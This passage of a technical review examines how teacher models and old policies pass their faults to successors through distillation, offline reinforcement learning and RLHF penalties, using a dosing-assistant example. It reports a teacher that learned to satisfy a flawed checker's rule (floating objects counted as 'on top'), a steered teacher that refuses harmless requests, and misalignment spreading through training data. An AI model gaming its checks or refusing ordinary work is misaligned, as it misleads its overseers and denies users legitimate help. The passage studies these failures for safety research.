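| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | 20.5 | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | 23.2 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 22.6 | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

Training on the teacher's answers passed on roughly the whole error. Training with forward KL passed on most or all of it, and training with reverse KL passed on almost none. The same contrast appeared when the teacher repeated an item's ID in the middle of the list and when it put a wrong number in a database query. The wrong number is more worrying because the query still runs but returns the wrong answer.

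The explanation lies in how strongly each method pushes on a rare choice. Let p be the student's probability of the error and q the teacher's, and write logit(p) for ln[p/(1 − p)]. In a simplified model with only two choices, one update changes the student's logit by

reverse KL: 2η · p(1 − p) · [logit(q) − logit(p)]

forward KL: 2η · (q − p)

where η is the size of the learning step. The factor p in the first line makes the difference. With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the push is about 0.008η under reverse KL and 0.4η under forward KL, or roughly fifty times as strong.

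Li and colleagues tested this account by changing only the size of one reverse-KL correction. They left the direction of every correction unchanged, but at the one decision where the list could end early, they enlarged the correction to its forward-KL size. The error then passed to the student in every run, for both pairs of models. They also ruled out some simpler explanations. A version of reverse KL that scored every possible token, and so didn't depend on the student making the error, still transmitted almost nothing in 42 updates. At a higher learning rate, reverse KL changed the model's parameters slightly more than forward KL did, but it raised the error rate by less than one point, compared with about 23 for forward KL.

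Reverse KL also gives only a weak push toward good behavior that the student rarely shows. Suppose a better teacher asks about kidney function half the time, and the student asks 2% of the time. The push toward asking is then about 0.15η under reverse KL and 0.96η under forward KL. Reverse KL may therefore slow the student's learning of behavior the developer wants, as well as its learning of the teacher's bad habits. Li and colleagues planted only errors and leave open whether rare good behavior is delayed in the same way.

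### Why reverse KL gives only limited protection

Forward and reverse KL both reach their minimum when the student matches the teacher, including its error, but reverse KL changes how quickly the student gets there. When Li and colleagues extended training from 42 to 210 updates, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired the error. Those three ended with error rates of 17–20%, close to the teacher's, while the other five stayed at or below one error in 800 samples. A clean result early in training is therefore weak evidence that a run will stay clean. Llama students acquired the error less often, and the experiments don't explain why. The formula also fails to predict the timing, since it estimates that no run would acquire the error within 210 updates.

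Errors transfer from teacher to student much faster when the student already makes them. Qwen3 students that initially made the error in at least 0.11% of their answers reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 updates. For another student, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%. To rule out an error rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 3,000 samples with no errors and has to know which error to look for. The dosing assistant's main fault is far above these thresholds. A student that already gives the standard dose immediately in 98% of conversations shares the habit with its teacher, so neither direction pushes it to change.

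A student can also pick up a teacher's rare error while training corrects a common error of its own. Li and colleagues built a student that often continued past the end of the list but never stopped early. Training it with reverse KL on a teacher with a planted tendency to stop early corrected the overrun but raised early stopping by 9 points. A teacher without the planted error corrected the overrun just as well and did not raise early stopping. The student uses the same parameters for both decisions, so training it strongly to stop after the eighth item can also teach it the teacher's tendency to stop after the seventh.

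Some common training choices weaken the protection further. On Qwen3, mixing in only 5% forward KL was enough to transmit the error. Some recipes also push the student past the teacher by extrapolating the difference between the student's starting point and the teacher. In a student that already made the error in 1.3% of answers, ordinary reverse KL raised the rate by about 20 percentage points, and extrapolation raised it by 48.

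The planted errors were simple, each depending on a single token. In a separate mathematics experiment with about 57 times as much training, students using reverse KL began using phrases of their teacher's that they had never produced before. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that reverse KL can pass on a teacher's misalignment through seemingly unrelated data more strongly than ordinary fine-tuning does. Reverse KL is still the better choice for a short run with a teacher whose errors the student doesn't share, and in these tests it barely reduced quality. Over a long run, the student's early error rate is a poor predictor of its final one.

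Developers often evaluate models with *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next token and can therefore miss errors copied from the teacher. If the correct token has a probability of 80% and the error has the other 20%, the error never appears in greedy answers. On Qwen3, greedy answers remained almost perfect while sampled answers contained the error at the teacher's rate.

### A checker with the teacher's blind spot

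Checking the teacher's outputs and training the student only on those that pass can remove faults that plain copying would keep. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on text-to-image models in *What to Practice and What to Trust*. In the main experiment, an automated checker located the objects in the teacher's images and compared their number and position with the prompt. Given the same 1,000 prompts, students trained on the teacher's first attempts scored 84.8 on new counting and position tasks, while students trained on images that had passed the check scored 90.5. The teacher itself scored 85.4.

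Checking did not remove a fault that the checker could not detect. The checker judged whether one object was on top of another by comparing the centers of the boxes around them, so a cup floating above a table passes. The teacher had been trained by reinforcement learning against a similar rule, and had apparently learned to satisfy it without physical contact between the objects. On 200 prompts that required contact, the original model scored 94.0 and the teacher only 77.3. Students trained on checked images scored between 84.9 and 88.6. In the direct comparison, checking lowered the contact score slightly, from 87.2 for unchecked first attempts to 86.0.

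Wang and colleagues then added 119 "on top of" prompts to the training set. A vision-language model later audited the 119 teacher images that the box checker had accepted and found floating objects in 40 of them. When the researchers replaced the box rule with a test for visible contact, the students' score rose from 84.2 to 89.9. The same change made no difference when the training images came from the original model, which rarely drew floating objects. The damage therefore required both a teacher that made the error and a checker that accepted it.

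They also varied the amount of bad data by starting with the better-checked images and swapping in floating ones that the box checker had passed. As the floating share of the 119 images rose from none to 28%, 55% and 82%, the students' contact score fell from 89.9 to 84.1, 81.8 and 76.1. At 82%, the floating images made up 9.8% of the whole training set. The score on the general counting and position tasks moved by no more than a point, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the problem. No human rated the images, but a second AI judge confirmed the benefit of the contact test.

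A developer can easily repeat this arrangement by accident, because the reward rule used to train the teacher is often at hand for filtering its outputs. In the dosing case, the rule might reward prompt and clear answers. The teacher learns to answer promptly, the filter accepts those answers, and the question about kidney function disappears from the student's training data. The filter can help only if it uses information that the teacher's reward lacked, such as the patients' test results.

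### Correcting the teacher or limiting its lessons

Another remedy is to train the teacher to predict the student's errors. Ordinary distillation trains the student to match the teacher's predictions, so the student copies any systematic bias in them. In *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026), the student first makes its own predictions on examples with known answers. The teacher then learns to predict the student's errors, the student subtracts the predicted errors, and the cycle repeats.

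Suppose the right answer is 10, and the teacher always reports half of whatever it tries to estimate. A student that copies the teacher's prediction ends at 5. With the new method, the teacher estimates the student's error instead. A student that starts at 0 has an error of 10, which the teacher estimates as 5, so the student moves to 5. The teacher then estimates the remaining error of 5 as 2.5, and the student moves to 7.5, then to 8.75, and so on toward 10. The teacher is still as biased, but its bias now affects how fast the student improves instead of where it ends up.

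Yamamoto and Wainwright construct a family of regression problems in which the teacher has a fixed bias and a different mix of cases from the student. They prove that their method's error on these problems shrinks toward zero as the amount of labeled data grows, at the best rate any method could achieve. They also prove that direct matching keeps a constant error however much data there is and however well the developer tunes the student. In experiments with distorted photographs, direct matching did slightly better when the distortion was mild, and their method did better when it was strong.

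The method needs correct answers for some of the data, which distillation normally doesn't require. It also needs a teacher that can detect the student's error at least slightly. If the teacher in the example returned zero instead of half, the student would never change. A dosing teacher that cannot identify patients with kidney disease would fail in this way, because it can't predict which of the student's doses are too high. The student will also learn any mistakes in the "correct" answers. The proof and experiments cover regression and image classification, so they don't show how well the idea would work for a conversational model.

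Sometimes the developer knows exactly where the teacher goes wrong and can avoid asking it about those cases. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a teacher that refuses nearly everything. They compared a language model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, derived a "refusal direction" from the difference, and added it to the activity while the model answered. The teacher rejected harmful requests very reliably, but it also refused to say who Larry Page is and warned a user that cleaning a showerhead could be harmful.

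The student was a copy of the original model. It wrote answers to 100 harmful requests, and training moved it toward the teacher by minimizing reverse KL on only 50 tokens, chosen because the teacher favored them when refusing. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for one Qwen model and from 2.9% to 0.9% for another. The two Llama models improved less, from 5.3% to 4.1% and from 3.8% to 3.5%.

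The four teachers refused 96.5% to 100% of 805 harmless requests. The students refused 1.2% to 4.0%, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% for the original models. The students had learned more caution about harmful requests without adopting the teachers' general tendency to refuse, although the refusal rate on harmless requests roughly doubled in both Qwen students, from 1.4% to 2.7% and from 2.2% to 4.0%. The researchers counted the students' refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss refusals worded differently.

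They did not test which part of the design kept the excessive refusals out. Reverse KL alone probably does not explain it, because the original models already refused more than 1% of harmless requests, and the planted error in *ErrOPD* passed quickly at much lower rates. The choice of training requests seems more important. All 100 were harmful, so the student received the teacher's guidance only where refusing was right, and training ended after about 25 updates. Similarly, if a dosing teacher is reliable for patients with healthy kidneys, a developer could leave all other patients out of the distillation data. The developer would need kidney test results for the patients in the training set, and the student would still need another source to learn what to do for the excluded patients.

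## Using past behavior as a prior or a boundary

A new policy that copies the old one perfectly performs no better than the old one. If the log also records rewards, a developer can try to improve on the old policy by estimating which actions led to higher rewards and letting the new policy choose them more often. The old behavior then serves either as a prior, which pulls the new policy toward the old probabilities, or as a boundary, which limits the actions the new policy can choose.

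### Learning from a log without new trials

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed log, without trying anything new. This suits fields such as medicine, where experiments are slow or dangerous. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. If a logged step earned reward r and led to state s′, training moves Q(s, a) toward

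r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′. Some of those actions never appear in the log for s′, so their values are extrapolations. Some extrapolations come out too high, and the maximum tends to select them. A learner that could act would try the overrated action, get a poor reward and lower its estimate. An offline learner never gets that correction, and the error spreads to the values of earlier states.

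A few records are not much better than none. Suppose an unusual treatment works for 60% of patients, and the log contains two patients who received it. There is a 36% chance that both did well, which would make the treatment look perfect. With ten such treatments, the chance that at least one looks perfect is about 99%. An optimizer would then select that treatment over one that worked for 90% of thousands of patients.

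In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) used an existing policy to generate 100,000 data sets in a simulated grid of only 25 squares with four possible moves, then trained a new policy on each. Ordinary offline learning improved on the existing policy on average, but fairly often it produced a catastrophic one, sometimes even from a large data set. This happened because the existing policy made some moves so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice.

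### Matching probabilities or staying within the support

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu et al., 2025) classifies the usual remedies by what they restrict. A *density constraint* limits how far the new policy's action probabilities can diverge from the old policy's. A *support constraint* allows any action to which the old policy gave more than some small probability. A *sample constraint* allows only actions logged for the current situation.

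The choice matters for the dosing assistant, which asks about kidney function 2% of the time. Suppose the rewards correctly show that asking is better. With a reverse KL limit of 0.5 nats, the successor can ask in at most about 27% of conversations. With a support constraint, it can ask every time if the cutoff is 1%, but never if the cutoff is 5%.

Mao and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If either direction of the KL divergence from the old policy π_b is at most 2ε, then

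J(π) ≤ J(π_b) + 2·R_max·√ε / (1 − γ)²

where J is a policy's expected total reward and R_max is the largest reward for one step. A poor old policy can therefore hold the new one back even if the log contains excellent actions.

A support constraint removes this limit by ignoring how often the old policy took each permitted action. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes one such method, InAC, whose policy is

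π(a|s) ∝ exp(A(s, a)/α) wherever π_b(a|s) > 0

Here A is the action's advantage over the policy's average, and α sets how strongly the policy favors better actions. If asking and answering had equal advantages, InAC would choose each half the time, while a KL penalty would keep the old rates of 2% for asking and 98% for answering.

Support constraints also allow rare bad actions to become common. If the old model recommended a double dose 2% of the time and a flawed reward favored that answer, the 1% cutoff would let the successor recommend it to everyone. The KL limit would hold it to about 27%. A developer should therefore use a support constraint only if the rewards can be trusted to rank even the old policy's rare actions correctly. The developer must also estimate which actions the old policy supported, which Mao and colleagues describe as difficult for complex data.

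### SPIBB and its count threshold

*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), the method that Laroche and colleagues propose, departs from the old policy only where the log has enough records. They call the old policy the *baseline*. The developer sets a threshold, N∧, and counts how often each action occurs in each state. If an action has fewer than N∧ records, the new policy must copy its probability from the baseline:

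π(a|s) = π_b(a|s) if N(s, a) < N∧

The rest of the probability in that state goes to whichever well-sampled action has the highest estimated value.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected reward is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = [4·V_max / (1 − γ)] · √[ (2/N∧) · ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ) ] − estimated improvement

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible total reward. A higher threshold reduces the possible loss but leaves fewer actions free to change.

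At practical thresholds, the formula gives a very weak guarantee. For the grid with 25 squares, a threshold of 20 and 95% confidence, it only limits the loss to about 128, although no policy there can score above 1. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would take roughly 33 million records per action. *More for Less* (2023) derives smaller requirements from the fact that each action can lead to only a limited number of next states.

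The better evidence for SPIBB comes from experiments. On the grid, a threshold of 20 kept the new policy safe relative to the baseline, and with large data sets the policy came close to the best possible score. In a simulated helicopter task, a standard deep learning method did worse than the baseline on average, while SPIBB did better. With a threshold of at least 8, SPIBB also improved the average of the worst 10% of runs. When the baseline was bad, however, ordinary offline learning safely improved on it, and SPIBB was too cautious on small data sets.

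### When the baseline is harmful

The "safe" in SPIBB means that the new policy performs not much worse than the baseline. Consider a rare group of patients for whom the standard dose is harmful. The baseline gives them that dose with probability 0.95 and a reduced dose with probability 0.05. The developer has 8 records of each dose, perhaps from a small study, and sets the threshold at 20. Neither dose has enough records, so the new policy keeps the baseline's probabilities and gives the harmful dose with probability 0.95.

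The rule does this even if all 8 patients on the standard dose were harmed and all 8 on the reduced dose were fine. If the dose made no difference, the chance of all 8 harmed patients being in the standard-dose group would be 1 in 12,870. But the rule depends on the number of records, not on the patients' outcomes.

More data from the baseline might not help either. Of 160 patients in this group, about 152 would get the standard dose and 8 the reduced one. The log would then contain clear evidence that the standard dose is harmful, but too few records of the reduced dose for its probability to rise above 0.05. The remaining 0.95 would have to go to the standard dose, because it is the only well-sampled action. The reduced dose would typically reach 20 records only after about 400 patients.

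Laroche and colleagues also tested a relaxed version that can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but cannot raise it. It has no formal guarantee but did better in most of their experiments. It would not help these patients, because with only two doses, lowering the probability of one means raising the other, which this version also forbids. If the log also had at least 20 records of referring such patients to a pharmacist, with good results, the relaxed version could move probability from the harmful dose to referral. The stricter version could do so only once the harmful dose also had enough records.

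The guarantee also applies only to the average over everyone, measured in whatever reward the developer recorded, so it doesn't cover any particular group or outcomes that nobody recorded. The counts can be misleading too. For the helicopter, Laroche and colleagues replaced exact counts with sums over similar states. If a medical system did the same, the count for patients with kidney disease could pass the threshold because healthy patients with similar messages had many records.

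Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the strict threshold with a budget for change in each state:

Σ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

The sum runs over the actions, and the error estimate e shrinks as records accumulate. For simplicity, let e be 1/√N and the budget 0.1. With 8 records of each dose, the new policy could lower the probability of the harmful dose from 0.95 to about 0.81. With 100 records of each, it could lower it to 0.45. This is a clear improvement for the rare group, but the guarantee is still relative to the baseline.

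Both methods need the baseline's probabilities, which a hospital usually doesn't have for its doctors. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from how often each action appears in the log, and prove a somewhat weaker guarantee. If the log includes a certain kind of patient but none of them received a reduced dose, the estimated probability of reducing the dose is zero, and SPIBB keeps it at zero. If the log contains no patients of that kind, the estimate gives every action equal probability, so SPIBB would pick a dose at random. A developer should send such patients to a person instead.

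### Why one matching strength cannot suit every situation

SPIBB stays closer to the old policy where there are fewer records. But even with plenty of records, the right distance from the old policy can depend on the situation. *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studies data in which past behavior varies much more in some situations than in others, a property called *heteroskedasticity*. For example, nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in many different ways, some dangerous.

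The simplest test is a maze with narrow hallways and wide rooms. The old policy always moves toward the goal in the hallways, but in the rooms, where wandering rarely leads into a wall, it moves away from the goal 80% of the time. A good new policy should follow the old one closely in the hallways and depart from it in the rooms.

A single penalty weight makes this difficult. Suppose the right move in a room has a probability of 5%, and the weight is low enough that the move's estimated advantage raises this to 90%, multiplying its odds by 171. If the learner mistakenly gives the same advantage to a move into a hallway wall that has a probability of 0.1%, that probability rises to about 15% at each step, and the agent has a 79% chance of hitting a wall within ten steps. A weight high enough to prevent this would leave the agent wandering in the rooms.

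Singh and colleagues tried two standard methods, AWR and CQL, at a range of strengths, and neither solved the maze at any of them. Strong settings reproduced the wandering, while weak ones led into walls. They also prove that when some states require a much larger departure from the old policy than others, even the best single strength may allow only a limited safe improvement.

Their alternative, ReDS, modifies CQL by training an additional policy to find actions that are common in the data but have low estimated value, and then lowering those values further. The main policy can therefore abandon a common bad action in a room without gaining the same freedom to try new actions in a hallway. ReDS succeeded in 80% of attempts at the maze.

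In three simulated robot-arm tasks, ReDS helped most where the data were most uneven. The second column gives the standard deviation, across states, of the divergence between a trained policy and the old one.

| Task | Unevenness of the data | CQL success | ReDS success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it | 48.7 | 6.5% | 15.1% |
| Sort objects into bins, easy | 7.9 | 31.2% | 31.4% |
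| Sort objects into bins, hard | 59.6 | 6.1% | 23.1% |

ReDS also beat CQL in aggregate on ten Atari games. In four larger navigation tasks with uneven data, it scored higher than CQL in three (73 against 55, 74 against 73, and 53 against 42) and lower in one (45 against 50). On standard benchmarks, where the data are much more even, the two performed similarly. For the robot arm and navigation tasks, the researchers chose the best saved version of each method by testing the versions in the task itself, which a developer with only logged data cannot do.

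The maze example also omits a case that matters for inherited faults, in which the old policy is consistently wrong. In the maze's hallways, the old policy is consistent because other moves would hit a wall. The dosing assistant is just as consistent in skipping the kidney question, which it does in 98% of conversations, but skipping it is a mistake. The logs look much the same in both cases, so a method that stays close to past behavior wherever it was uniform would preserve the mistake along with the necessary caution.

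### Later ways to set the boundary

Later methods adjust the limit more finely. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the strength of a constraint is crucial to its success, and proposes an automatic adjustment to avoid tuning it by hand for each data set. Mao and colleagues instead let the learner consider new actions near each logged one, within a radius of

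ε · exp(−α · A(s, a))

The search radius is small around actions with high advantages and large around those with low ones. With ε = 20 mg and α = 1, the search could move about 54 mg from a logged dose with an advantage of −1, but only about 7 mg from one with an advantage of +1. This helps if the advantages reflect patients' health. If they reflect only prompt answers, a harmful standard dose given promptly may have a high advantage, and the search will stay close to it.

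*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) takes its boundary from demonstrations that are safe but possibly slow, and its goal from demonstrations that perform well but may be unsafe. The new policy should resemble the high-performing demonstrations as closely as possible while using only state-action pairs that the safe ones support. A classifier estimates that support, with a cutoff that rejects just under 1% of the safe examples.

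With ten demonstrations of each kind, DexDICE stayed within the safety limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks. A close alternative that matched the safe demonstrator's probabilities did so on 32. But DexDICE had the highest reward among the safe methods on 19 tasks, and the alternative on 9. The support constraint therefore increased reward without keeping the policy within the safety limit on more tasks. In a trial with a real mobile robot, DexDICE reached the goal in all ten runs and never came too close to an obstacle. It took an average of 17 seconds, compared with 36 for a policy cloned from the slow, safe runs. Ten runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

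Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their policy has zero probability of entering the unsafe region if the classifier is accurate enough. In the proof, they count everything outside the safe demonstrator's support as unsafe and explicitly assume that everything inside it is safe. The guarantee also doesn't cover the trained policy, because that policy gives some probability to every possible action. Moving each proposed action back inside the boundary reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

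An error in the "safe" demonstrations can do more damage under a support constraint than in cloning. A cloned policy repeats one careless doctor's habits only as often as they appear in the data. Under a support constraint, the new policy may adopt those habits every time if they pass the cutoff and the high-performing demonstrations favor them. Seo and colleagues report that DexDICE tolerated moderate corruption of the safe data, but a developer should still review rare actions inside the boundary before letting the policy take them often.

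### The "Safe Manifold" in language models

The same choice between matching and support arises when developers train language models on mathematics problems with an automatic check of the final answer as the reward. This training makes successful answers more likely, but it can eliminate other valid approaches. When a token leads to a wrong answer, training lowers its probability, and most of that probability goes to tokens that are already likely. A valid alternative with very little probability gains almost none. A KL penalty preserves more of the alternatives, but it also works against making correct answers more likely.

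*Anchored Policy Optimization* (APO; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a looser limit. It defines a "Safe Manifold" at each point in the text as the reference model's K most likely next tokens. The model can concentrate its probability freely after a correct answer, but after a wrong one, training lowers the probability of the tokens the model used and raises the combined probability of the others in the set.

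To choose K, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B written solutions to 1,000 problems, one token at a time, and checked where the actual next token ranked among the model's predictions. It ranked first 83.84% of the time and in the top eight 97.47% of the time, so they set K = 8.

Both figures compare the model with only one written solution per problem, so the first does not support Wang and colleagues' interpretation that relying on the top choice would lose about 16% of valid reasoning paths. If the solution continues with "therefore" and the model prefers "so", the token counts as a miss, though the reasoning may be identical. The 97.47% is also hard to interpret. If misses were independent, a 100-token solution would stay inside the top 8 throughout only about 8% of the time, but the model might still solve the problem in other words.

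The training results are more informative. The table shows their averages over five mathematics benchmarks. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of single attempts that were correct, and the second is the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 or 256 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 / 71.9 | 27.7 / 77.0 | 18.8 / 55.1 |
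| Reward only | 42.7 / 70.6 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 25.1 / 43.8 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 37.8 / 72.9 | 44.5 / 75.1 | 22.0 / 47.0 |
| APO | 43.6 / 73.4 | 50.7 / 78.1 | 25.5 / 47.1 |

APO had the highest single-attempt accuracy on all three models, beating the KL penalty by 3.5 to 6.1 points but training on the reward alone by only 0.4 to 2.0 points. It also preserved more alternatives than training on the reward alone, but on Llama its solve rate over many attempts was 8 points lower than the untrained model's. Applying the KL penalty only after errors gave 46.8% on single attempts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the timing of the penalty does not fully explain APO's advantage.

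APO's pull raises the total probability of the set of alternatives, but it doesn't protect any particular one, because a single token could supply nearly all of that total. The pull on each token is also proportional to its current probability, so a token that training has almost eliminated recovers slowly.

In this method, a token is "safe" if the reference model assigns it a high probability, which the researchers take as a sign that it is probably valid. They did not test whether these tokens lead to harmful answers. For the dosing assistant, the eight most likely tokens could include both the first word of the kidney question and the number of milligrams in a harmful dose.

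Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a correct path may lie outside the set, but argue that ignoring it makes little difference because the model would almost never sample it. That is reasonable for training that relies on the model's own samples, but a developer can also add good answers from elsewhere. Without such answers, if the reference model's eight most likely opening words all begin a direct answer, the pull toward those words after a harmful answer only makes other direct answers more likely.

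## What the KL penalty in RLHF preserves from its reference model

Anchored Policy Optimization removes the KL penalty, but most RLHF still uses one. If training reaches its optimum, a formula gives exactly how much of the reference model's behavior survives. For the dosing assistant, the result depends on whether the reward model scores asking about the kidneys above answering immediately, and by how much.

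### The optimum and the odds rule

For a prompt x, RLHF seeks the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the sum runs over all possible responses y, and r is the reward model's score. Now define another policy,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

in which Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and putting the result into the objective leaves

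β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*)

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so training can reduce only the remaining KL divergence, which reaches zero when π equals π*. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference" in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

For two responses A and B, Z(x) cancels:

π*(B)/π*(A) = [π_ref(B)/π_ref(A)] · exp(Δr/β), where Δr = r(B) − r(A)

The new odds between two responses are the reference's odds times a factor that depends only on the reward difference and β. If the reward model gives both responses the same score, the factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. This holds for any β above zero, so a developer who lowers β to let the model move further from the reference's behavior doesn't change the odds between these two responses. Both may become less likely if a third response has a higher score, but their probabilities fall by the same proportion.

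The dosing assistant's reference model asks about kidney function (B) with odds of 1 to 49. With β = 0.1 and no reward difference, the trained model still asks 2% of the time. If asking scores 0.2 higher, the rate rises to about 13%, and if it scores 0.5 higher, to about 75%. The odds become even when the difference is 0.1 · ln 49, or about 0.39.

These differences are small. Developers usually fit the reward model with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the share of raters who prefer B to A is 1/(1 + exp(−Δr)). A difference of 0.2 means that 55% of raters prefer the kidney question, and 0.39 means that 60% do. With β = 0.1, a modest majority can overcome a strong habit. With β = 1, the majority would have to be as lopsided as the habit, because even odds would require a difference of 3.9, or 98% of raters.

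How strongly a given β keeps a model close to its reference depends on the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two teams that both report β = 0.1 may therefore be constraining their models to very different degrees.

The exponential also magnifies small errors in the raters' judgments, so the reference model does little to protect a good behavior that it rarely showed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the odds rule to trace how a systematic shift in the raters' state affects the reward model and then the policy. If a shift moved raters from indifference to a 52.5% preference for the immediate answer, Δr would be −0.1, and the assistant would ask in 0.7% of conversations instead of 2%.

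Even a reward based on patients' health can leave most of the habit of not asking in place. Suppose asking adds 1 point of reward for the 14% of patients with kidney disease and subtracts 0.1 points for everyone else because of the time and annoyance. Both groups send the same message, so the policy can't tell them apart, and the average gain from asking is 0.14 − 0.086 = 0.054. Because this is positive, the best policy without a KL penalty would always ask. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy asks only 3.4% of the time, up from 2% in the reference model.

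A and B each stand for many possible wordings. The rule applies exactly to the two groups if all wordings within a group score the same. Otherwise, a ratio of averages of exp(r/β) replaces exp(Δr/β), and when β is small, the best-scoring wordings dominate those averages. One especially smooth wording of the standard-dose answer could therefore limit how often the model asks the kidney question, even if the typical direct answer scores lower than the question.

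### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) want a model's answers to match the proportions of human opinion on questions where people legitimately differ. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, they show that RLHF misses this target even with a perfect reward model, because under the odds rule the result also depends on the reference's proportions. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the kidney question and β = 1. The trained model asks it 60% of the time if the reference asks it half the time, but only 3% of the time if the reference asks it 2% of the time.

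They call the extreme case *preference collapse*. If the reference model gives one of two responses practically no probability, the trained model does the same, however many people prefer that response. To see whether this happens in practice, they generated two responses to each prompt and compared the reference model's preferences between them with the reward model's. With both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model often gave one response nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

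Differences in length may explain much of that result, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so 20 extra tokens with an average probability of one half make it about a million times less likely. The experiment compared exact wordings, and an assistant could give each wording of the kidney question a tiny probability and still ask the question in half of its conversations. The lopsided figures therefore don't show that RLHF suppresses whole kinds of behavior to the same degree.

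The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied responses. The ideal policy is then proportional to exp(r) and no longer depends on the reference model. In a test on OPT-1.3B, the model stopped producing natural text. Its *perplexity*, which is high when a model assigns text a low probability, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. The reference model had kept the policy away from a vast number of meaningless strings, on which the reward model was unreliable.

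The working version uses the reference again, applying the variety bonus only to responses that the reference gives at least a certain probability. It keeps a KL penalty for the rest, so they remain tied to their old probabilities. This version reduced the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The measure again compares pairs of exact wordings, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would ask a necessary question.

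Matching the raters' proportions is a sensible aim for matters of taste but a poor one for safety. If 60% of doctors recognize that the assistant should ask about kidney function, the assistant should ask whenever it is needed, not 60% of the time.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) separates two effects that the KL penalty combines. One part of the penalty rewards variety, and the other rewards responses that the reference finds likely. Giving them separate weights, α for variety and β for the reference, changes the ideal policy to

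π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α)

If β is half of α, the reference's odds enter as their square root. The kidney question's odds of 1 to 49 become 1 to 7, so the assistant asks it 12.5% of the time even if the reward model scores both responses the same. But the developer must be willing to accept a similar increase for every rare response. With equal reward scores, the odds of a dangerous answer would rise from 1 to 10,000 to 1 to 100.

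### Whether another divergence removes the bias

Xiao and colleagues also claim that replacing the KL penalty with any other *f-divergence*, a broad family of measures that includes forward KL, would leave the bias in place. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the formula needed to test this. With a forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), the optimum is

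π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ(x) − r(x, y))

where λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If two responses have equal rewards, their denominators are equal too, and the reference's odds survive exactly as before. Xiao and colleagues are right about that case.

The two directions give very different results once the rewards differ. The table applies both formulas to the dosing example with β = 0.1. The same β may not constrain training equally in both columns, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

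| Reward advantage of asking | Raters who prefer asking | Asks under reverse KL | Asks under forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 5% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 13% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | over 99.99% | 95% |

Forward KL lets a rare response become common on slight evidence. It also keeps some probability on a common response that the reward strongly disfavors. When 88% of raters prefer asking, the assistant still skips the question about 5% of the time under forward KL, compared with about one time in ten million under reverse KL.

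Xiao and colleagues' further claim that preference collapse would occur with any f-divergence is false for forward KL. Forward KL weights each response by its probability under the reference, so a response that the reference never gives raises the penalty only by taking probability from other responses. With β = 0.1 and a reward advantage of 0.2, the ideal policy would give such a response half the probability. Their general formula omits λ(x), which cancels for the usual KL penalty but not for forward KL.

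This freedom has limited practical value, because a model that learns from its own responses has to produce the kidney question before it can learn to prefer it. Forward KL also leaves the model free to learn a harmful response that the reference never gave and the reward model overrates.

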